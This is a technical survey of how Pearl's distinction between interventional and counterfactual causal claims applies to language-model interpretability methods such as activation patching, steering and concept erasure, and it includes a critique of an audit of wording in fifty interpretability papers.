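# Interventional and counterfactual claims in language model interpretability

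## Interventions, counterfactuals and the randomness that separates them

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text, the prompt, and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the activations encode and which of them the model uses to compute its output. One common method is to change an activation and see what happens to the output.

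Researchers often describe the result of such an experiment as counterfactual, but the word has a narrow meaning in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. An interventional claim is about what happens when someone sets a variable to a value, on fresh runs or on average. (A run is one execution of the model on one prompt, including its random draws.) A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one observed case if a variable had been different and every unobserved source of randomness had stayed the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, complain that researchers who study language models use Pearl's terms "casually and at times imprecisely", especially "counterfactual".

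Researchers use these terms loosely, but they also disagree about what it takes to answer a counterfactual question. Some hold that editing activations never yields more than interventional evidence. Others hold that a network with no randomness answers the counterfactual question automatically, that the answer depends entirely on the random draws that pick the words, or that running the model a second time is enough to answer it.

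### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl arranged causal questions as three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of each. An associational question is what a symptom tells us about the disease, an interventional question is whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin, and a counterfactual question is whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

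The last question is how someone who took an aspirin and lost their headache would have felt that same afternoon without the pill. Researchers can run a trial to compare people who take aspirin with people who don't, but they cannot observe the same person on the same afternoon both with and without it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as an example. At the associational rung, a researcher asks whether certain activations predict refusal. At the interventional rung, the researcher asks whether replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. At the counterfactual rung, the researcher takes a particular prompt that a user has already used to get the model to comply, and asks what change to the activations would have made it refuse that time.

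The associational quantity is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where X happens to be x. The interventional one is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x. The counterfactual one is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials can estimate the interventional quantity, but computing the counterfactual one requires structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

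### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each endogenous variable, meaning each variable the model explains, from its causes and from outside noise. Exogenous variables represent this noise. The model does not explain them, but it gives them a probability distribution. Once the exogenous variables have their values, the equations determine the endogenous ones, at least in models without causal loops.

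Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two dice, where the dice are the exogenous variables, X is their sum and Y is their difference. An observer who sees that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is 0, because only a pair of ones adds up to 2. Suppose instead that somebody reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. This is a do-operation, which replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations and the distribution of the exogenous variables unchanged. The probability that the difference is 0 is then one in six, because misreporting the sum doesn't affect the dice.

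A counterfactual calculation takes three steps, which Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, set out following Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous variables from what one observed. The result is usually a probability distribution over their values.
2. Action: apply the do-operation, replacing the equation for the variable in question.
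3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the altered equations, using the exogenous values inferred in the abduction step.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a numerical example of this from medicine. A quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. A drug keeps resistant patients alive and kills the rest. Without the drug, survival depends on resistance and another hidden factor. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop. Among people who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks effective. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did.

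We can also ask whether the drug would have saved the patients who went untreated and died. In the abduction step, we find the hidden conditions compatible with going untreated and dying. There are two, one with resistance and one without, and given how the doctors prescribe, resistant patients make up only 2.2% of these deaths. In the action step, we set treatment to "yes". In the prediction step, the equations imply that a treated patient survives exactly when resistant, so 2.2% of these patients would have lived.

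The 25% and the 2.2% come from the same change to the same equation and differ only in the distribution of the hidden variables. The interventional calculation uses their distribution in the whole population, as if drawing new patients, while the counterfactual calculation uses their distribution among the patients who actually died. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes evaluating a counterfactual quantity in general as passing the same exogenous values through several altered versions of the model.

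### A switch, a coin and two mechanisms

The equations were given in the medical case, but they are usually unknown, and experiments may not be able to determine them.

Suppose a device has a switch and an output that is either 0 or 1. For each use, the device tosses a hidden fair coin that also comes up 0 or 1. In model A, the output equals the coin when the switch is on and the opposite of the coin when the switch is off, so for any given toss, moving the switch flips the output. In model B, the output equals the coin whether the switch is on or off.

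| Hidden coin | Model A, switch off | Model A, switch on | Model B, switch off | Model B, switch on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over many trials, an experimenter gets a 1 half the time under either model, whether they set the switch to "on" or "off". The average effect of the switch is therefore zero in both. Passive observation can't distinguish the models either. If a separate fair coin sets the switch, each of the four combinations of switch and output occurs a quarter of the time in both A and B. More data would not help, because they would only make the estimates of these identical probabilities more precise.

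Suppose that in a single use of the device, the switch was on and the output was 0. Would the output have been different if the switch had been off? In the abduction step, we infer that the coin was 0, since in both models that is the only way to get an output of 0 with the switch on. In the action step, we turn the switch off. In the prediction step, we read the output from the top row of the table, which gives 1 in model A and 0 in model B. The probability that the output would have been different is therefore 1 under A and 0 under B, and no experiment that measures averages can show which is correct.

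Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the same pair of mechanisms with a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would have lived if the mechanism is A but died anyway if it is B. A trial finds the same recovery rate in both arms even under A, because the treatment then rescues as many people as it kills.

Using the device twice on the same toss, once with the switch on and once with it off, would distinguish the two models, but nobody can run the equivalent test on a patient. The review *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), citing the statistician Philip Dawid, concludes that any statement about how the noise under one intervention relates to the noise under another is untestable in principle, because nobody can observe the two together. How far this conclusion applies to programs is a separate question, because an experimenter may be able to save and reuse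 a program's random numbers.

The example also extends to n outcomes, as *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) shows. In one model, the device ignores its input and gives a random output. In the other, it applies a random permutation, which sends every input to a different output. In both models, each input gives each output with probability 1/n. But if the input had been different, the output would have been the same in the first model and different in the second.

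The amount of counterfactual information that interventions leave undetermined can also grow with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) builds a family of 2^m models, each with 2m binary variables, that all give the same result in every experiment that sets variables to fixed values. For nearly every model in the family, describing its counterfactual answers would take roughly m more bits, even given all of those results.

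Some kinds of additional evidence can help distinguish the two mechanisms. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) starts from the same pair and adds data on a second cause of the output. In its worked example, if the second cause alone determines the output, no joint model can contain a switch that always flips the output. This rules out Model A, even though nobody has observed the two causes together.

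### How general the problem is

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the switch is the normal case in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The theorem covers structural causal models that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. Two rungs collapse for a given model if every other model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher one, so that the lower-rung facts settle all the higher-rung ones. If one drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse between any two rungs would be zero.

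The argument that interventions and counterfactuals differ resembles the switch example. It takes two settings of the exogenous variables that lead to different outcomes under some intervention, and swaps those outcomes between the settings with a small probability. Done properly, the swap leaves the results of all experiments unchanged, because averages don't depend on which setting produced which outcome. But it changes the joint distribution of outcomes under different interventions, which is what counterfactuals are about.

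The gap between association and intervention is, if anything, worse. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that observational data never determine all the interventional facts without further assumptions. Neural networks provide examples of this gap. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink hue was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same sort. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Hue-based labels disagree with shape-based labels at the same rate, as one would expect if the networks had learned to rely on hue.

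The theorem is limited to what can be determined from data alone. A quantity is identifiable when the available evidence and the stated assumptions together fix it to a single value. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of causal inference consists of finding modest assumptions that make a higher-rung quantity identifiable from lower-rung data.

Observations and experiments can sometimes settle counterfactual questions, and determinism can produce such exceptions. Suppose a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. Any model that matches this one on observations and experiments must also have Y copying X for every setting of the noise, since otherwise its experimental results would differ. Its counterfactual answers therefore match as well, because there is no randomness between cause and effect that could make them differ. Such cases have probability zero when models are drawn at random, but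 language models are engineered, and a large part of each one is deterministic by construction.

### A language model in two stages

When a language model writes, it goes through two stages for every token. The first is the forward pass. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h, and computes from h a score for each token in its vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues write the score, or logit, of a token w as

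ℓ(w) = (E h + b)_w

where E is a matrix and b a list of constants, both fixed by training. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp ℓ(w) / Σ_v exp ℓ(v)

with the sum running over all tokens v. For a given prompt and given weights the whole calculation is fixed arithmetic. The same holds for common adjustments such as keeping only the k best-scoring tokens, which Ravfogel and colleagues count as part of the forward pass because they are fixed functions of the scores.

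In the second stage, the draw, a random number generator picks one token according to the probabilities, and the forward pass runs again on the text with that token added to the end. A small early difference can grow quickly because every later score depends on all the tokens already chosen.

In a structural causal model of this process, the scores and tokens are endogenous variables and the random draws are exogenous. Ravfogel and colleagues also treat the weights as endogenous, so editing the weights is an intervention like any other. The prompt, the weights and all the draws together determine the entire text.

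A model's token probabilities don't determine how a sampler turns a random number into a token. Suppose the only candidates are "he", with probability 0.51, and "she", with 0.49, and that editing an activation changes these to 0.49 and 0.51. One sampler draws a random number r between 0 and 1, lists the tokens alphabetically, and picks "he" if r is below the probability of "he" and "she" otherwise. Another works the same way but lists the more probable token first. Both reproduce the probabilities exactly, before and after the edit. If r is the same with and without the edit, the alphabetical sampler's token changes only when r lies between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2% of the time. The other sampler's token always changes, because the edit reverses the order of its list.

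This closely parallels the example of the switch and the coin. We can measure how often the edited model writes "she" without knowing how the sampler works, but we need to know how it works to determine whether this particular "he" would have been "she". Ravfogel and colleagues explain that the exact sampling mechanism is irrelevant to associational and interventional questions but essential to counterfactual ones. They use a mechanism based on noise from the Gumbel distribution and acknowledge that other choices are possible.

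### Four ways to edit an activation

Interpretability researchers have several techniques for changing what happens inside the forward pass, and four of them recur throughout the debate.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run. A researcher might run a model on a sentence about "the key" and on the same sentence about "the keys", copy the activation at one layer from the plural run into the singular one, and see whether the next verb becomes plural. Joshi and colleagues write the operation as do(h := h̃), after which the model computes everything downstream as usual.

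Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its output. Ravfogel and colleagues, for instance, tested a version of LLaMA with a steering method meant to make its answers more truthful.

Concept erasure removes from a representation the information that identifies a concept's value. Many methods assume that a concept such as gender or grammatical number occupies a subspace of the activation space, then find that subspace and project it out.

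Concept flipping changes a representation so that it encodes the opposite value of a concept, such as plural instead of singular, whereas erasure removes the concept's value. MiMiC, one of the steering methods in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, comes close to flipping by transforming the activations for short biographies of men so that their mean and covariance match those for biographies of women. It is hard to determine whether any such transformation leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

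Komanduri and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable to a constant and cut it off from its causes, from soft ones, which change how the variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing the dependence. Patching is a hard intervention, because the copied value stays the same whatever the current prompt would have produced at that point. Steering, erasure and flipping are normally soft, because the edited activation still depends on the original.

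All four act in the forward pass, between the prompt and the scores, and don't alter the sampling step. Comparing next-token probabilities with and without the edit therefore involves no randomness. If the model instead generates text, each new token requires a random draw. Unless the edited run reuses the original run's random numbers, it gets fresh ones, and the difference between the two texts reflects both the edit and chance.

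## What interpretability papers mean by "counterfactual"

Interpretability researchers use "counterfactual" in several senses. In Pearl's sense, every unobserved source of randomness stays as it was. Researchers also use the word for prompts, false sentences, activations and a general idea of what a cause is. The table lists seven uses.

| Use of "counterfactual" | What changes | What stays fixed |
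|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompt | The prompt | The model, and the pairing of each prompt with its counterpart |
| Small input change that alters a decision | A few inputs, by as little as possible | All other inputs and the decision system |
| False fact to edit in | Some of the model's weights | As far as possible, everything else the model has learned |
| Altered representation | An internal activation | The prompt and the weights |
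| Output of a patched run | An activation copied from another run, and whatever the model computes from it | The rest of the run |
| Dependence in David Lewis's sense | Whether the cause occurs | As much of the rest of the world as possible |
| Pearl's third rung | A variable in one observed case | Every exogenous variable |

Authors differ in how much of the last column they specify. An experiment is loosely counterfactual if its authors call it counterfactual without saying what they hold fixed.

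### Different inputs

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. Every prompt comes with "counterfactual inputs", meaning contrasting prompts. One prompt states that a box is brown, asks its colour, and offers gray, black, white and brown as answers A to D. The contrasting prompts for this task include ones that reorder the options or use different answer symbols, so that the right answer is no longer D.

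The researcher runs the model on the contrasting prompt and patches some of the resulting activations into the run on the original prompt. This can test a proposed circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher believes does the task. If patching only components outside the circuit hardly changes the model's predictions, the circuit passes the test.

The benchmark explicitly requires each prompt to always have the same counterparts, because the choice of counterpart largely defines the task. For example, the model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses between Mary and a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary". The benchmark paper discusses noise less, but it has little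 need to. Its circuit scores compare the logits of two answers, which the forward pass computes without any random draw, and it measures the models' accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

Some researchers use "counterfactual" only for prompts whose correct answer differs from the original prompt's. Mueller (2024) calls this too narrow in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, and some of the benchmark's contrasting prompts have the same correct answer as the original.

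An older use of "counterfactual" concerns automated decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations meant to let people understand, contest and change such decisions without having to study the algorithm. For example, an applicant might be told that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes changes to as few things as possible, and changes them by as little as possible.

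Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a claim that the system would have returned a different score if the named variables had been different and "all other variables had remained constant". The claim describes the decision system rather than the applicant's life, since someone who earned £15,000 more might well have a different job too. They suggest calculating changes in income and career together when this is more realistic.

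Counterfactual explanations also don't require knowledge of what causes what outside the system. If someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, they would not have trusted the person under another star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Wachter and colleagues compare their approach to Pearl's because both change particular variables. If the decision system has no randomness, anyone with access to it can check the explanation by entering the new income.

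### False facts

In research on editing models, "counterfactual" usually means untrue. For example, GPT-2 XL reliably completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed ROME, a method that changes the model's weights so that it answers "Paris" instead. To test ROME, they built a dataset of false statements called CounterFact. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), it has 21,919 records, each with a subject, a relation, the correct answer and a false answer to replace it.

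*AKEW* (2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the maker of the iPhone 5 from Apple to Iveco. It contrasts such edits with real updates, such as the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The same operation on the weights could make both changes. The Iveco edit is counterfactual only because Iveco does not make iPhones, so the word here describes how a sentence relates to the world and does not refer to runs or random draws.

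Meng and colleagues are nevertheless explicit about what they want to keep fixed. They treat a weight matrix W in one layer as a memory that turns keys, which stand for subjects, into values, which stand for what the model recalls about them. ROME replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that solves

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

where K and V hold the existing keys and values, k\* is the key for the Space Needle and v\* is a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The new fact has to go in exactly, while the old ones should change as little as possible. The procedure for choosing v\* also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the edit moves the tower without turning it into something else.

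Researchers have to measure whether everything else stays the same, so CounterFact includes "neighbourhood" prompts, which test whether the edit has changed the model's answers about other facts. It also includes paraphrases of each edited statement, where the answer should change.

### Altered activations and patched runs

Mueller's own definition is one of the broadest. He calls an activation counterfactual if a component would not naturally take that value on the given input. This covers a value copied from another prompt, the component's average over many texts, and zero. Setting a neuron to zero therefore counts as a counterfactual intervention, even if no prompt would produce that value. The benchmark paper repeats an argument from earlier studies for using contrasting prompts, which is that they only set components to values the components take on some input.

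The definition mentions no condition other than the input. A researcher could therefore edit an activation, let the model write a paragraph and call the result counterfactual without saying whether the edited run used the same random draws as the original. That experiment would be counterfactual only in a loose sense. The definition also doesn't require the edit to change just one concept.

Other authors apply the word to what comes out of the edited run. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* uses "counterfactual faithfulness" for a set of scores that help choose between rival circuits in a toy network. It treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the model as its environment, and it starts from two runs, one on a clean sample and one on a corrupted sample. There are two tests on the circuit:

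- Put the clean circuit into the corrupted run, and see whether the clean output comes back.
- Put the corrupted circuit into the clean run, and see whether the clean output disappears.

The other two tests do the same with the environment. Several circuits had perfect scores on the tests that moved the circuit. One circuit scored best on the tests that moved the environment, tied only with variants of it that had different internal connections.

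The post specifies for each test which part comes from which run. It also notes that swapping activations this way compares two computations, whereas Pearl's do-operation works within one.

### Dependence

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for a theory of what causes are. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that interpretability researchers who call a method causal generally mean that it uses counterfactual interventions. The survey credits the idea to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 account, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

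Interpretability researchers turn this into a measurement, the indirect effect. For an input x, an internal component z and some measure m of the output, the survey defines it as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the component's natural value on x and z₂ is the value the researcher puts in its place. If the difference is zero, the output does not depend on whether z takes the one value or the other. The idea of dependence comes from Lewis, but the do-operation in the formula is Pearl's notation for the second rung.

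The formula holds x fixed but has no variable for random draws. This omission matters only if m is a property of sampled text, such as whether the model refuses a request.

Meng and colleagues measured a version of the indirect effect. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject of a factual prompt, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer, and then restored a single internal state to its clean value. They state that they kept the same noisy representation of the subject when they restored the state. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state at layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. Each comparison is about one prompt, but the average over them is the sort of quantity that belongs on the second rung.

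Dependence in Lewis's sense isn't always transitive. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder too. Similarly, one component of a network can affect a second, which affects the output, even though the first has no effect on the output.

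Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had looked for components that affect the model's output. It found one that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none that feed into that component. When Mueller looked for components that affect this one, he found detectors for specific numbers, for sequences of numbers and for increasing sequences. Whether the test found a dependence on these detectors therefore varied with the effect being measured. His paper also discusses causes that such tests miss because another cause would have produced the effect by itself.

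### The strict sense

Ravfogel and colleagues use "counterfactual" in Pearl's sense and state that they hold fixed the noise behind the observed text. They typically ask how a sentence GPT2-XL has already written would have read if an edit had been in place when the model wrote it.

Joshi and colleagues also require that "all other external factors" stay fixed. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written in that run if its layer 5 activation had been the one it produces on "The Colosseum is in". They don't think patching the activation is enough to answer this.

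Aaron Mueller co-authored that paper, wrote *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, and is the first author of both the benchmark and the survey. The broad and strict senses therefore don't belong to separate groups of researchers, and readers have to work out from each experiment which sense applies.

### An audit of fifty papers

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of interpretability papers is stronger than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 and gave each claim two rungs. The method rung is the highest rung the experiment can support. Training a classifier to read a concept off the activations (a probe) is associational, while patching, ablation and steering are interventional. The claim rung depends on the wording. "Correlates with" is associational, "mediates" is interventional, and "encodes", "represents",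 "computes" and "the circuit" are on the third rung. The gap is the claim rung minus the method rung, or zero if the wording is no stronger than the method.

One of the 186 claims rested on conceptual analysis and had no method rung, which left 185. Of these, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. The typical one-rung gap is a patching experiment described as finding "the circuit", and the typical two-rung gap is a probe that leads to the claim that the model "encodes" something. Joshi and colleagues therefore report that 53.5% of claims (99 of 185) had wording that can be read as stronger than the method. The rate was about the same in abstracts (72 of 135 claims) as elsewhere (27 of 51), so the need for brevity in abstracts doesn't explain it. These counts evidently include the claim without a method rung. The rate varied more by type of paper, from an average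 of 35% in applied papers to 64% in papers that look for circuits.

Joshi and colleagues then made a more conservative count. They excluded 12 of the 99 claims because the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, which might be a naming habit. This left 87 of 185 claims with a gap, or 47.0%. They conclude that the rate is between 47% and 54%, depending on how one treats such phrases.

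That range is too narrow because it reflects only one of the choices they made. Resampling the papers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The choice of annotator matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned the rungs in interactive sessions with some human oversight. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the claims again from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with gaps ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large), with an average of about 51%. Claude Opus 4.5's share was 41.9%, 11.6 points lower than in the interactive sessions. "Roughly half" fairly describes the middle of these results, but a different model could have produced an estimate of a third or two thirds.

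Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the seven models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung. They had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement, so the models met it for methods but not for wording. All seven agreed on the claim rung for only 34.4% of the claims. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that the classifications are right, because the models learned from overlapping text, including interpretability papers, and may share the same mistakes. The human checks were small. People compared 43 claims from 12 papers with the originals and found that 16% needed corrections, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

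The rules for assigning verbs to rungs are a bigger problem. The instructions to the models put "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers in the same appendix treats "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. If a probe is the evidence that a model encodes plurality, the claim has no gap under the checklist but the largest possible gap under the instructions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean that a classifier can read the information off the activations. The rules also make no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" is on the same rung as "encodes", though only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap had a note about an explicit hedge.

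No experiment in the sample reached the third rung either. The audit lists 36 claims with associational methods and 150 with interventional ones, which accounts for all 186. Any claim with a third-rung verb therefore had a gap, whatever the experiment behind it, so the headline figure depends heavily on which verbs the audit assigns to the third rung.

The third rung in the audit is also wider than Pearl's. It includes claims that a circuit is the only one that does a task, which are not about what would have happened in one observed case. The audit counts the step from finding a circuit to calling it the only one as a gap of one rung. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues say this step is not a mismatch between rungs, because the problem is evidence that doesn't rule out alternatives. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often researchers make strictly counterfactual claims without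 the evidence for them. It also didn't count uses of the word "counterfactual".

The annotation measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, so a gap between a paper's wording and its methods doesn't mean that the finding is wrong. One of the papers that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate the annotation claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm that a model learned. Its wording goes one or two rungs beyond its methods, but several groups have independently replicated its findings.

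## The view that patching and steering give only interventional evidence

Joshi and colleagues hold that a patching or steering experiment shows what happens when a researcher changes an activation, but doesn't by itself show what one particular run would otherwise have produced. They start from the rule that evidence from one rung of Pearl's ladder can't support a claim on a higher rung. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem backs this rule for nearly every causal model when the researcher has only data and no further assumptions. They then ask what the researcher did to the model in each common method.

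### A probe, a patch and a steering vector

Suppose a researcher records the activations at layer 12 while a model reads texts labelled positive or negative, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from those activations. This probe is right on 92% of held-out texts. Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that a linear classifier can read sentiment off layer 12, but reject the conclusions that the model represents sentiment there and that layer 12 computes it. The researcher only recorded activations, so the probe could reach 92% whether or not the model uses the sentiment information. Joshi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes did well on randomly assigned labels, so some of a probe's accuracy may come from memorisation.

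Their interventional example is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Given "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", a model should continue with "John". Much of the research on this task uses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and on a version with the names swapped, copies the activation of head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9) from the swapped run into the original run, and checks whether the output moves from "John" towards "Mary".

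If the output changes substantially, the researcher can conclude that intervening on head 9.6 affects how the model completes these sentences under the tested conditions. A probe could not support that conclusion, because the head's activity might only correlate with the answer. But the result does not establish that head 9.6 is the mechanism for the task, since other heads may produce the same answer in other ways. Nor does it show that the head matters on every prompt of this kind. That would require a reason to think the effect carries over to new prompts, a property causal inference researchers call transportability.

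Joshi and colleagues treat steering in the same way. The researcher adds a vector v to an activation h with strength α and measures

p(y | do(h := h + αv))

for several values of α. If the model refuses more often as α grows, the researcher has a handle on refusal. It doesn't follow that the model has an internal refusal variable. The vector may mix refusal with other concepts, another vector may work just as well, or the vector may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The stronger claim would be more plausible if the vector also worked on other kinds of text, changed little else, and combined predictably with the rest of the computation.

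### The quantity a patching study estimates

A patching study usually reports an average:

effect of S = E[ m(x; do(h_S := h̃_S)) − m(x) ], with x drawn from D

Here x is a prompt from a collection D, h_S is the activation of a component or set of components S, h̃_S is the value the researcher replaces it with, and m measures the output. For a single prompt, the difference inside the brackets is the indirect effect from the previous section with its sign reversed. The quantity depends on the researcher's choice of D, h̃_S and m.

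In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then gives "clean", which the model should pair with "dirty". The corrupted version pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the examples no longer show a pattern. For each attention head, the researchers average its activation over uncorrupted prompts, insert that average into the corrupted run, and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises. They average the rise over the prompts in each dataset, then over the datasets.

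The average effect is measured on prompts with scrambled examples, and it weights small and large datasets equally. The patch is a mean over many clean runs, which averages out anything specific to one run. The metric is the probability of a single token, so if that probability is already close to 1, it can barely rise even when the token's logit increases.

As in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the choice of contrasting prompt also helps define what a study measures. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one type of contrasting prompt that swaps the symbol of the correct answer and another that swaps its content.

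Joshi and colleagues add that a patch changes how the rest of the network processes the altered value. The measured effect may therefore partly reflect where the patch came from or how the researcher inserted it.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) rederived the patching quantity from causal mediation theory. They showed that the effect credited to one component also includes interaction effects, which measure how much that component's influence depends on the states of the others. Suppose the model produces the right name only if two heads both carry it, and neither does in a corrupted run. Restoring either head alone changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, but restoring both brings back the answer. In the GPT-2 name-completion circuit, the researchers found components that patching missed for this kind of reason, and others whose importance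 it inflated. They also proved that the interaction grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and is negligible where the model is nearly linear between them. Ranking heads by their individual scores can therefore miss a mechanism that only a search over combinations would find.

### What one particular run requires

In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a model has complied with a user's prompt. A researcher might want to know whether a steering vector would have made it refuse that time. Steering carries out the action step of Pearl's counterfactual calculation, but abduction and prediction require a structural model, which specifies what else determined the original reply and how.

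Suppose the model complies with this prompt in 60% of runs without the vector and in 20% of runs with it. These interventional rates don't settle what would have happened in the one observed run if the vector had been added. If every run that complies when the vector is added would also have complied without it, the vector turns 40 of every 60 compliant replies into refusals, so the chance that it would have worked on this one is two in three. If those runs would all have refused without the vector, it turns every compliant reply into a refusal, including this one. The measured rates fit both cases and everything in between. To get a single probability, the researcher needs an assumption about which random draws the run with the vector shares with the run without it.

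This is why Joshi and colleagues describe most counterfactual statements in interpretability as "L2 claims narrated counterfactually", where L2 is their label for the interventional rung. For example, an experiment may show only that removing a component lowered the probability of a kind of answer, on average, over a set of prompts. Describing that result as "The model would not have given this answer without this component" makes it sound like a claim about one run. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision" in their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

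The argument is strongest when the outcome depends on chance, as a sampled reply does, and weaker for next-token probabilities, which involve no random draw. In the Eiffel Tower example, Joshi and colleagues ask what in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris", but they don't name any such factor. Their open questions include when patching a transformer gives the same result as a counterfactual calculation, and whether anyone can construct tasks on which interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ.

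They also draw the line between interventional and counterfactual evidence inconsistently. The instructions for their audit put patching on the third rung when the question is about one particular prompt. The instructions also put causal scrubbing there, which tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations in ways that should preserve its behaviour if the hypothesis is right. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite causal scrubbing as an example of interventional evidence. Their argument therefore supports the claim that a patching study gives only interventional evidence when it reports an average and doesn't say what it holds fixed for each case, but not the broader claim that patching can never be counterfactual.

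### Evidence on the wrong rung and evidence that fits several explanations

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence, and a study can have both faults. In a rung mismatch, the evidence comes from a lower rung than the claim needs. In an identification gap, the evidence is on the right rung but fits several explanations.

Concluding from the sentiment probe that the model uses sentiment is a rung mismatch. A more accurate probe wouldn't fix this. To support the conclusion, the researcher would have to change the part of the activation that carries sentiment and see whether the output changes.

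An identification gap needs a different remedy. Suppose a researcher finds that patching a set of heads changes the model's choice of name, and calls that set *the* circuit. The patching shows that such a set exists, but other sets might have the same effect, and patching the same heads on more prompts wouldn't rule them out. The researcher has to test the alternatives or defend an assumption that excludes them.

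Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, what a researcher can learn about a model depends on the tests available. If every honest answer in a dataset is also formal, a feature that picks out the honest answers fits the labels "honesty" and "formality" equally well. To decide between the labels, the researcher needs data in which honesty and formality vary separately.

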